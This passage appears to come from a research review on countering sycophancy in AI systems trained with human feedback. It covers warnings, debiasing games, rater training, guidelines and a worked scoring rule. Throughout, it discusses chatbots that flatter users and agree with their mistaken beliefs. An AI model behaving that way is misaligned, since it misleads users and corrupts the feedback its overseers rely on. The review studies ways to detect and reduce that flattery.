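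A warning can also state the speaker's aim without identifying any errors. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants read the general warning and also learned which way the chatbot would argue. The general warning alone reduced the change in participants' opinions by 3.2 points and the more specific one reduced it by 3.5, so the extra detail made no detectable difference. But each estimate could be off by more than 3 points. Participants would also have discovered the chatbot's aim as soon as it started arguing.

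DiGiuseppe and Robison found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced persuasion more than telling them about a bias in no particular direction. This comparison does not isolate the effect of giving more detail, because the undirected message also mentioned that AI companies try to correct the bias, and the messages about bias against a party appealed to people's party loyalty.

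Telling people to "check whether the answer leaves out the other side" may be better than warning them about compliments, although it is closer to a guideline than to a warning. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of their chatbots' conversations: flattery, agreement, and the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning. The share of supporting arguments best predicted how conversations affected the gap between people's choices, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts.

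The timing of a warning may matter as much as its wording. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a test of protections against dark patterns, manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies. A just-in-time warning, with no added step to make people stop and think, led them to comply with the tactics less often, but they did not flag more of the tactics or report greater awareness of them afterwards. This is roughly the reverse of Ibrahim and colleagues' result, where people's opinion of the chatbot changed more clearly than its influence on them.

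In the same experiment, people who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more of the manipulation tactics but were not significantly less likely to comply. These exploratory comparisons also suggest that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate, so researchers who judge a warning by asking people whether they noticed manipulation could wrongly conclude that it works or that it doesn't.

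### Rules that rely on awareness

Some legislation is based on the assumption that people who know about a risk can protect themselves from it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention bills about companion chatbots in California and New York, and say that recent proposals focus on telling users that a chatbot is AI. The basic banner in their experiment told users this and had no detectable effect. But the participants were adults in a research study who probably already knew they were talking to a machine. The experiment cannot show how the same message would affect a child who has come to think of a chatbot as a friend.

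Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

The other requirements matter because the part about automation bias refers to what overseers know, not how many errors they catch. An organisation could remind its staff of automation bias every day without learning whether they had become better at rejecting wrong outputs.

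### From users to paid raters

None of the participants in these chatbot experiments were paid to rate answers given to other people. The closest experiment on annotators, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju in 2019, did not involve chatbots. They asked crowd workers to judge whether statements were biased, and compared reminders with other ways to reduce the influence of the workers' own opinions. Workers with strong opinions tended to give biased labels, even when they were experienced, but the researchers showed that this bias could be reduced. A rater who reads praise for a stranger may have no such opinions to set aside.

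Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, unlike raters, were judging their own conflicts. A person who admits that the chatbot was flattering them may also have to admit that they treated somebody badly. A warning might work better on a rater, who reads the same conversation with no conduct of their own to defend. But flattery may also affect raters less to begin with, which would leave less bias to remove and more risk of overcorrection.

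Raters also differ from users in that their job is to judge how good an answer is. The banners hardly changed what participants went on to believe or do, which is the important outcome for users, but the impact banner did lower participants' ratings of the chatbot's responses by 0.14 standard deviations. A warning that does little for users could therefore still change the data that raters produce.

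It is less clear whether the warning would improve those data. Every reply in the experiment came from a sycophantic chatbot, so participants may have given lower ratings because they recognised the flattery or because the banner made them harsher about everything. When raters choose between two answers, the warning would help only if it lowered their rating of the flattering answer more than their rating of the plain one, and only when the flattering answer was the worse of the two.

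The persuasion experiments may be a better guide when the problem is a convincing argument for something false. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study faced this problem when they compared correct answers with persuasive misconceptions. Warning them that answers can be one-sided might have made the misconceptions less convincing, but it might equally have weakened their confidence in the correct answers, which were also meant to explain and persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants made this kind of mistake when they resisted the economists' view.

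Raters may also see the same banner above thousands of answers, whereas the people in the chatbot experiments each took part in a single session. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it, much as hospital staff can stop noticing alarms that are usually false. They suggest varying the message or showing it only where errors are especially likely. A rating programme could, for instance, show a warning only when the user has stated an opinion and one answer agrees with it much more strongly than the other. That would also avoid making raters suspicious of every polite answer.

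### Warning an AI judge instead

Companies that use AI judges can put the warning in the judge's instructions, so that it accompanies every pair of answers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this with three models and seven biases, naming the relevant bias each time. The judges' scores rose in 13 of the 21 combinations and fell slightly in seven. The largest gains came when wrong answers cited invented authorities. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 78.8% correct to 90.6%, and the weakest of the three models, a version of Google's Gemma 4, went from 51.0% to 74.8%. Of the 106 pairs Claude had judged wrongly, the advance warning corrected 62, while asking it to review its decision afterwards corrected 28. However, every wrong answer in this test cited an invented authority and no correct answer did, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer with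 a citation. The test therefore could not detect overcorrection. In ordinary use, where good answers also cite sources, the same warning could make a judge less accurate.

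## Teaching people to recognise and counter biases

People who are warned about a bias still have to work out whether it affects them and how far to adjust. Training can add personal feedback and coaching, the last two of Fischhoff's four strategies. In the best-known experiments, about an hour of training reduced several biases, and much of the improvement remained two or three months later. But none of those experiments involved flattery or AI outputs, and short lessons about AI have had mixed results.

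### A game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), which was funded by a US intelligence research agency, compared two kinds of training in two experiments on paid volunteers in Pittsburgh. About 240 people completed the laboratory session in each experiment. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias (looking for and favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). The second covered anchoring, social projection (assuming that other people think as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

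Some participants watched a 30-minute video in which a narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and the narrator suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering other explanations. Viewers did no exercises and got no feedback on their own errors, so the video is more like a long warning than the other training is.

The others played a computer game for about an hour. In the first experiment, they searched for a missing neighbour and cleared her of a crime. Each of the three levels followed the same pattern:

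1. Players made decisions on limited evidence, for instance about how to test a suspicion.
2. Experts then explained the biases, with examples and ways to avoid them.
3. Players estimated how biased their own decisions had been, and saw feedback on how biased they actually were.
4. They practised on new problems and learned straight away whether they had got them right.

Everyone took tests of the three biases before the training, straight afterwards, and online 8 weeks (first experiment) or 12 weeks (second) later. The table shows how far each bias fell from its starting level, as an effect size (d). These figures measure change within the same people, so they are not directly comparable with differences between separate groups.

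| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

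The game reduced overall bias scores by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second, and about three quarters of that reduction remained at the follow-up. The video reduced them by 19% and 26% immediately, and by about 20% and 19% at the follow-up. It worked about as well as the game against anchoring, and by the follow-up it also roughly matched the game against representativeness. Errors of representativeness usually break a rule of logic or statistics, so a viewer who learns the rule can work out the right answer. But a rater has no such rule for working out how much better an answer seems because it contains praise.

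The video taught people to name the biases better than the game did. On a 100-point test of recognising biases in written examples, viewers' scores in the first experiment rose from 35 to 69 and players' from 36 to 59. Yet the players became less biased than the viewers. A rating programme that judges its training by a quiz on definitions could therefore pick the less effective course.

### Was it the training?

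Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. Yoon and colleagues ran a study of 277 people in Boston, using the game and video from the second experiment and a control group that took a five-minute break between the two tests. The control group's overall scores improved slightly, but its members did not become detectably less prone to anchoring or social projection. The game and video groups each did better than the control group by more than 1.2 standard deviations overall, although the video group's advantage on social projection was not statistically significant.

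Each person in a fourth group watched and listened to one player's game live, including the feedback, but could not talk to the player. Observers improved nearly as much as players overall, regardless of how biased the player they watched was. If this holds for raters, a trainer could take one person through the exercises while others watch. But players improved more than observers on social projection, and Yoon and colleagues tested everyone only once, straight after the training.

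The tests' scoring also leaves room for overcorrection. In one question, people said whether it was good that US Supreme Court justices serve for life, then estimated what percentage of Americans agreed with them. Polls showed that 60% thought it was not good. Someone on that side scored 0.2 out of 1 for guessing 92%, but scored 1 for guessing either 60% or 5%. On the anchoring questions, estimates that missed the correct answer in the direction away from the anchor also got full marks.

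A rater who had learned to reject every flattering answer would get full marks on a flattery test scored like this. The representativeness questions avoid this problem because each has a logically or statistically correct answer. Trained people also did much better than the control group on those questions, so overcorrection cannot explain all of the benefit.

### Training the blind spot itself

A separate team built a game called MACBETH, in which players act as intelligence analysts trying to prevent terrorist attacks and lose points for biased decisions. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame* reports three experiments with the game on 1,949 students at two American universities. In all three, students perceived a smaller gap between their own bias and other people's after they played. Eight weeks later, this gap was 37–41% smaller than before they played.

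Students were better at recognising the blind spot in a written example straight after the game, but by eight weeks they had lost most or all of that improvement. They had apparently kept the more modest view of themselves while forgetting much of what they had learned about the bias.

The researchers also varied the game to find out what mattered:

- Explaining the biases openly, and not only deducting points for them, improved students' knowledge but did not reduce the blind spot further.
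- Immediate feedback worked no better than feedback at the end of a scenario.
- An hour's play reduced the blind spot no more than half an hour's.
- Playing a second time improved knowledge in all three experiments, but its effect on the blind spot was inconsistent.

Everyone in these experiments played some version of the game, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The fall in bias could therefore partly reflect students answering similar questions several times. Between a fifth and a third of the students also did not complete the final survey.

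Reading alone can also shrink the blind spot. The same paper describes an experiment by Pronin and Kugler in which people read a short article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about unconscious influences and the limits of introspection. They later showed a smaller blind spot than a control group.

All these results come from asking people how biased they are. Someone who has just learned that everybody underestimates their own bias can admit to more bias without judging anything differently. A smaller blind spot may make raters more willing to use feedback, but it doesn't show that their ratings have improved.

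### Does training carry over to other tasks?

Raters would learn from a limited set of examples and then judge answers on every subject. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, point out that training is useful outside a laboratory only if its effects last and carry over to other contexts.

Morewedge and colleagues found some carry-over within their own tests. The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, but the tests covered six. Players also improved on the three untaught forms, and they were still better at avoiding them eight weeks later.

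Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, hid their test in an ordinary course. Graduate business students in Paris volunteered for a free session with the same game. Each student also had to solve a business case in class, some before playing and some after. Different staff taught the class, and nobody there mentioned the game.

The case put the student in charge of a motor-racing team that had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the prize money favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. The case is a disguised version of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

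In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 untrained students chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones, a relative reduction of 19%. Some copies of the paper give 29%, but the journal's abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages. Students who had played the training game six or seven weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played it 11 days earlier. Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it.

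The students had picked their own training dates, so those who played the training game early might already have been better decision-makers. They did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. To check, Sellier and colleagues compared only the 50 students who played within a day before or after the case. If differences between early and late players explained the effect, it should have shrunk in this group, but 50.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 85.7% of the untrained ones. The result also held when the researchers adjusted for grades and reflective thinking.

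A harder problem is that the cautious choice, withdrawing from the race, was also the right one, so training that only made students more wary would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, and that this did not explain the effect. But a student can withdraw out of caution and still feel confident about the decision. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have shown whether the training improved students' judgement or only made them more cautious. For the same reason, a test for raters needs to include flattering answers that are correct.

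### Professionals inside and outside their field

Paid raters have experience that students lack, so training could have less bias to correct. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested over half of the analysts who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European government. They analysed results from 56 analysts and 116 master's students in related subjects.

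The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, then worked through the motor-racing case as a group. Before and after the training, they answered questions about how to test a hypothesis, some about national risks and some about everyday matters.

The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students on questions both inside and outside the analysts' field. Training reduced the bias in both groups and on both sets of questions, with no sign that it helped analysts less. This is encouraging for raters who move between subjects, although the two sets of questions differed only in subject and required the same kind of reasoning. After training, analysts still gave the biased response more than a third of the time on average.

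Participants' blind spots also shrank a little, but not most in the people whose confirmation bias fell most. The two seem to be separate problems, so reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

There was no untrained comparison group, so the improvement may include some benefit from practice. Everyone took the second test on the same day as the training, so it is not known how long the improvement lasted.

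### How much to expect

Morewedge and Scopelliti co-wrote all of these studies except those on the blind spot alone, and the US intelligence research agency that paid for their first experiments also funded the MACBETH study. A broader review suggests that the usual benefit is much smaller. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education. Trained people did better than control groups by 0.26 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means the average trained person did better than about 60% of untrained people. The game may be better than typical training, but its tests were also unusually close to what it taught. Yoon and colleagues' questions, for example, had the same structures as problems players had practised.

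People who volunteer to improve their decisions may also try harder than raters whose employer sends them on a course. Raters have another reason to be cautious if they think the company will judge them on how often they reject flattery.

The biggest gap is in subject matter. The training taught people to search for evidence against a hypothesis but gave them no practice in separating the quality of a text from its tone. Confirmation bias is still somewhat relevant to AI outputs, since a rater who agrees with a user may look only for reasons why the agreeable answer is right.

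### Two lessons about AI

Courses about the limits of AI are closer in subject to a rater's work, though most are shorter and offer less practice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a full text on ChatGPT and its limits or only the text's general introduction. The full text included screenshots of real errors, and students spent about four minutes on it.

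Each student then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's worked solutions, four correct and four wrong, and decided whether to use each solution. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

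Students who read the full text were stricter and seemed worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. With so few students, the true difference in this ability could be much smaller. The only statistically significant result was that students who read the full text accepted correct solutions less often.

Students who rejected a solution had to choose from four other answers. Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list so that nobody could reject it automatically and come back to it later. A student who rejected a correct solution therefore had no right answer to choose. In ordinary use, someone might work through the puzzle, see that ChatGPT had been right and change their mind, so the design made unnecessary suspicion more harmful than it would usually be. But the design did not create the difference in how often the two groups rejected correct solutions.

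Rejecting a wrong solution was also little help to students who could not solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, students rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones, so taking longer did not clearly improve their judgment.

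Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which briefly warning people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced their overreliance on it. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI made people less likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to ignore good advice. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently.

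*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a longer, two-hour lesson at a French middle school, which included group exercises and an explanation of how chatbots fail. In the exercises, pupils predicted whether a question would get a useful reply, asked a chatbot, judged the result, and then revised the question or asked another. The exercises covered different subjects from the later test but had pupils practise much the same steps.

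Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete question as it stood | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete question as it stood | 74.4% | 79.2% |
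| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop rejected more of the incomplete questions, but not significantly more of the complete ones. They also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately. They scored higher on a combined measure of how well they told complete questions from incomplete ones, but the difference was not significant (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28). The researchers think the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed.

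The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the two groups may have differed in scientific ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker students, their absence would have inflated the workshop group's results.

The two lessons differed in more than practice. The French pupils had the full exercise on paper, so they could see what a suggested question left out. The Estonian students could find an error only by following a plausible argument closely enough to see where it went wrong. The French pupils could also ask the chatbot for more, while the Estonian students could only accept or reject an answer. Paid raters are often in the same position as the Estonian students, with a finished answer that they cannot question and may not be able to check.

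The researchers explicitly left sycophancy out of the French workshop. A course on flattery would need its own exercises and test.

### A version for paid raters

A rating programme could copy the game's structure without building a game. The course below would take 60 to 90 minutes, about as long as the game, plus time for judging test answers. None of these experiments tried such a course on raters, so the programme should treat it as a trial.

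1. **Measure first.** Mix about 100 matched pairs, one version flattering and one plain, into each rater's ordinary work. At two minutes a pair, this takes a little over three hours of paid time. Raters who show no bias can skip the course, which might otherwise teach them to overcorrect.
2. **Explain the bias for about 15 minutes.** Use real answers from the programme, and show flattering answers that are good as well as bad ones.
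3. **Let raters estimate their own bias, then show them their record.** This copies the part of the game that challenges the blind spot. A rater who expected to choose the flattering version half the time may find that they chose it 69 times out of 100.
4. **Practise in three short rounds, with feedback after each.** The flattering answer should be the better one in half of the pairs, so that marking it down automatically earns no more than guessing. Each round should use different subjects and different kinds of flattery, from open compliments to evidence that supports only the user's side.

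Feedback should explain which flaw made the worse answer worse, because raters who are told only that they were wrong may conclude that they should trust flattering answers less. For difficult subjects, the exercises also need to show raters how to check a claim. Otherwise, raters may reject a wrong solution but be unable to find the right one, as happened with the Estonian students.

The company can make a fair comparison by assigning training dates at random. Half of the raters take the course now and the other half take it two months later, so everyone still receives the training. Just before the second group starts, both groups judge the same new answers, mixed into ordinary work without a reminder. This shows whether the benefit has lasted eight weeks. To detect a change in discrimination as small as the one in the earlier worked example, with 50 raters in each group, the company would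 need each rater to judge at least 26 correct and 26 wrong answers.

A test in the week after training would show whether a poor result at eight weeks meant that raters had forgotten the course or that it had never worked. Another test at 12 weeks would match the longest published follow-up. After that, the programme would have to rely on its own tests to decide when raters need a refresher. It should also test raters on each new version of the model, because they will have practised on the old model's flattery and the new one may flatter differently.

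## Training raters on guidelines and scored examples

The courses in those experiments taught people about a bias. A rating programme can also teach raters what a good answer is, so that they have a standard for judging a flattering one. Psychologists who study job appraisals have compared the two approaches.

### Naming errors or teaching a standard

Error training describes common rating errors, such as leniency and halo, and tells raters to avoid them. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) tested it on 123 college students, who watched short videotapes of actors doing two jobs and rated how well each actor did the job. Trained students showed less halo, although the effect was uneven across the two jobs. Their ratings were no more accurate than those of untrained students.

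In Hedge's *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations*, error training reduced rating errors but also made the ratings less accurate. Training in observation and decision-making raised accuracy, while rating errors stayed the same or increased. This fits the near-zero correlation between error and accuracy in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, since raters can avoid halo (giving someone similar scores on every trait) by spreading their scores out, without judging more accurately. People rating AI answers who are warned about flattery can similarly mark down every flattering answer.

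According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because error training had produced inconsistent results. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard through practice ratings and feedback. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, describes a 90-minute session for students who were about to rate videotaped managers talking to a difficult employee:

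1. The trainer explained that the job had several separate parts, such as resolving conflict and motivating the employee, and that raters should watch for behaviour relevant to each.
2. The trainees received the rating scale and discussed what each part meant.
3. The trainer gave examples of behaviour and explained why a manager who acted that way deserved a 7, a 5 or a 2.
4. The trainees rated a manager, compared their ratings as a group and learned the correct score for each part. They then did the same with a second manager.

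The correct scores came from experts who had studied the scripts beforehand. Pulakos compared this session with two others of the same length. In one, students memorised particular behaviours and practised counting them without judging whether they were good or bad. In the other, students did a role play unrelated to rating. The 144 students then rated six more managers. Half of each group scored the managers on a seven-point scale, and the other half reported how often each behaviour had occurred.

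Students who had learned the standard were the most accurate on the seven-point scale, followed by those who had practised counting and then the role-play group. On the counting form, only practice in counting helped. A rating programme should therefore match the training to the task. Raters who judge overall quality need a standard, but raters who mark factual errors may benefit more from practice in finding errors than from discussing what separates a good answer from an excellent one.

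*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed research on four training methods, including error training and frame-of-reference training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The improvement depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the largest gains was in differential accuracy, which is how closely a rater's scores for different people on one part of a job follow the correct scores. This is encouraging for RLHF, which depends on how raters rank answers.

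Frame-of-reference training combines an explanation of the standard with practice and feedback, and most studies tested all three together. A later experiment, *Rater training*, separated their effects and used a more demanding control group than earlier research. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback improved it further. The explanation made raters agree with one another more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

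If this result holds for AI raters, sending them a longer guideline document could raise agreement without improving their judgment. A company that checked its guidelines by measuring agreement, or paid raters for agreeing, would mistake the higher agreement for better judgment.

### What AI companies told their raters

For the InstructGPT project (2022), Ouyang and colleagues gave contractors a written standard for judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful answer used clear language and was not "overly long or rambling". A truthful answer corrected false assumptions. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and replying that it was "not totally clear" would be misleading.

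The instructions also covered conflicts between these qualities. Raters normally had to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could choose the other one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

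Those rules applied to the final evaluations. When the contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. That order could favour flattery if a rater thinks of encouragement as help. The instructions printed in the paper cover length and false premises, but not praise or agreeing with the user's opinions. The question about the customer assistant might even allow flattery, because raters have to imagine receiving the answer themselves. Chatbot Arena voters, who do receive the answers, tended to favour agreement even on invalid moral claims.

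OpenAI selected its raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. Candidates also replied to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of 7, with a rough cutoff of 6.

Screening does not seem to have increased agreement among the raters. The screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group, whom OpenAI hired through the same vendors without the test, agreed about 77% of the time. The test may still have been useful, because it was meant to find people who judged as the researchers did. All 19 contractors who answered a survey said the instructions had made their task clear, but raters still disagreed on about a quarter of the comparisons.

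Other projects gave raters more or less freedom. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes several of them:

- In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues explained their task with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made themselves.
- In 2022, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement.
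- In the same year, DeepMind asked raters whether an answer had broken specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

Anthropic let the crowdworkers who produced its HH-RLHF dataset largely apply their own idea of a good answer. Sharma and colleagues found a preference in that dataset for answers that matched the user's beliefs. The earlier audits therefore provide little evidence of how strongly flattery would sway raters who had learned a company's standard.

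### Turning "beware of flattery" into a scoring rule

Suppose a user writes: "I'm going to sell candles for £12 each. They cost £7 to make, and my rent and other fixed costs are £3,000 a month, so I need to sell 250 a month to break even." The user has divided £3,000 by £12 and forgotten the cost of making the candles. Each sale leaves £5 towards the fixed costs, so the user needs to sell 600 a month.

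"Beware of flattery" does not tell a rater what score to give a friendly reply to this message. A scoring rule could:

1. **Check the claim.** Find out whether the figure or belief that the user is relying on is right.
2. **Score correctness.** Give 4 points if the answer gets the matter right and says so clearly, 2 if it hints at a problem that the user could easily miss, and 0 if it endorses or ignores a mistake.
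3. **Score tone.** Add 1 point if the tone suits the user and any praise is deserved. Do not take points off for warmth.

Correctness is scored in steps of two points and tone adds at most one, so a pleasant tone can never make an answer outscore a more correct one. The guideline would then show how to apply this rule to two answers.

**Warm and correct: 5 points.** "Working out your break-even point before you open is a smart move. One thing to fix: each candle costs £7 to make, so a sale leaves you £5, not £12. You'll need to sell 600 a month." *Reason: it corrects the figure and shows why (4), and the praise is deserved (1).*

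**Warm and wrong: 1 point.** "Working out your break-even point before you open is a smart move. Once you reach 250 sales a month, your costs are covered and the rest is profit." *Reason: it repeats the mistake (0), and at 250 sales the user would lose £1,750 a month. The opening praise is still deserved (1).*

Both answers open with the same compliment, so raters can see that the 4-point difference comes entirely from the arithmetic. Raters can also use the rule to score cases that a warning leaves unclear. A blunt but correct answer gets 4 points, while a warm answer that says only "you may want to double-check your costs" gets 3.

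A rater could conclude from these two examples that disagreement earns points, because the correct answer disagrees with the user and the wrong one agrees. The guideline also needs a version of the message in which the user has correctly calculated 600. For that version, a warm answer that confirms the figure gets 5 points, and one that "corrects" it to 250 gets no points for correctness.

This rule mainly affects the quality gap from the earlier business-plan example, by specifying how much a mistake matters. It cannot help raters find a mistake harder to spot than this one.

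Given the results in *Rater training*, raters should read the examples and also score new answers themselves before seeing the official score and the reason for it. If the programme collects choices between two answers, raters should practise on pairs, since Pulakos found that training worked best when it matched the rating form.

### Can people learn to follow a rule?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how far training can get people to follow a rule when making choices. In the delivery task described earlier, one group learned a points rule: choose the route that had earned more so far. Another learned a position rule: choose the route with the highest possible final score, which is the points earned so far plus the most the vehicle could still earn. The rules lead to different choices when, for example, the vehicle on one route picks up a coin but drives away from the destination.

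The training resembled a frame-of-reference session. Participants first learned to calculate the relevant score, with feedback. They judged six pairs of routes without guidance, then read a worked example and judged six more, learning after each whether they had been right and why. The researchers then warned them against certain ways of choosing, such as picking a route merely because it had more points so far, and gave them a final six pairs with feedback. The whole session, including 50 real pairs, took roughly half an hour, based on the $7.50 the researchers paid and their target of $15 an hour.

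They also tried displaying the relevant score beside each route without telling people to use it. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

| What the researchers did | Rule | Control group | Group with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | Points | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the score | Position | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people on the same task | Points | 53.7% | 75.5% |
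| Trained people on the same task | Position | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then gave them a new task | Points | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then gave them a new task | Position | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training worked about as well as displaying the correct score. This is useful because a real rating programme has no correct score to display. Trained people still broke their rule about a quarter of the time on the task they had practised.

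The points rule carried over to the new task, which involved a spaceship and different point values, but the position rule did not. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a more complicated calculation and then a second task. People who had learned the position rule reported more difficulty focusing and less confidence in their calculations, although they agreed with their rule more than the others did. Another possible reason is that the control group already followed the position rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room for improvement. AI raters move between subjects all day, so this result favours giving them short rules like the one for the candles.

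The training may be less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Besides the training, the trained groups saw a different question above each real pair, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the measured effect includes a constant reminder of the rule. The researchers also removed people who failed comprehension or attention tests. On the original task, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the points group and only 1 of 11 from the position group. The 10 people left in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

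Another experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards the points rule. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well choices matched the position rule. In a version of the task that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards another. A company could easily replace "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer leaves the user better informed?", but it would need to test whether raters understood the new question as intended.

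All of these tasks used a small grid with a fixed points system, so anyone could find the choice the rule required by doing the arithmetic. Raters can't judge a reply about a business plan this way, except in unusually simple cases like the candles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect that people may struggle to apply ideas like these to language model outputs. A rule that people can learn may also still be a poor one, since labels from people who followed the points rule led to comparatively poor driving.

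### The case for simply telling raters

Some people think the problem of sycophancy has an easy solution. In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant predicted that sycophancy from RLHF would mostly disappear, at least on common tests of it, if developers did three things:

- tell raters to avoid sycophancy;
- show them a few good and bad answers;
- include plenty of training prompts on which models are likely to be sycophantic.

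The participant argued that ordinary people can easily recognise the sycophancy in those tests, and that RLHF can discourage any fault raters can see. It should therefore fail only where raters cannot identify a bad answer even with help from AI. The participant did not claim that the method would catch subtle flattery. They added that anyone who says human feedback is failing should show that raters miss the fault and that obvious remedies, such as telling raters about it, do not work.

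This prediction is about guidelines with examples, applied to well-chosen prompts. The weak results from warning banners are therefore little evidence against it, and confirming it would not show that warnings alone work. It implies that if one group of raters has the guidelines and another does not, a reward model trained on the first group's labels should score corrections above agreement wherever the user's mistake is obvious. Sycophancy should remain mainly where raters cannot tell that the user is wrong.

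Earlier findings make the first half of the forecast plausible. The Prolific raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had no clear preference for mild flattery, and annotators in the Community Alignment dataset slightly disfavoured agreement with invalid moral claims. If raters are already close to neutral, a clear rule and a few examples might be enough to make them favour correction. The training results from the delivery task also suggest that people can learn to apply a simple rule in half an hour.

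The second half matters more as models improve. An instruction to avoid sycophancy would not have helped Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers tell which claims were false, or Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators find a model's errors. And if a company trains on customers' thumbs-up clicks, its guidelines for raters have no effect on those clicks.

The same participant suspected that raters may not be the main cause. A reward model might learn to score answers higher when they sound like a typical assistant, and typical assistants flatter. The findings on length and jargon show that reward models can learn to give high scores to features that people dislike. In that case, the choice of prompts may matter more than the instruction. Raters who already prefer the correction would need to see enough cases in which flattery and correctness conflict, so that their choices train the reward model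 to score correctness above flattery. A test that changed both the guidelines and the prompts could not show which had made the difference.

### Whose standard do raters apply?

Guidelines change whose opinion the ratings express. If a company teaches raters what to prefer, their ratings may measure how well it taught them instead of what they would have preferred on their own. OpenAI acknowledged this about InstructGPT, writing that it was "aligning to our preferences", meaning those of its researchers.

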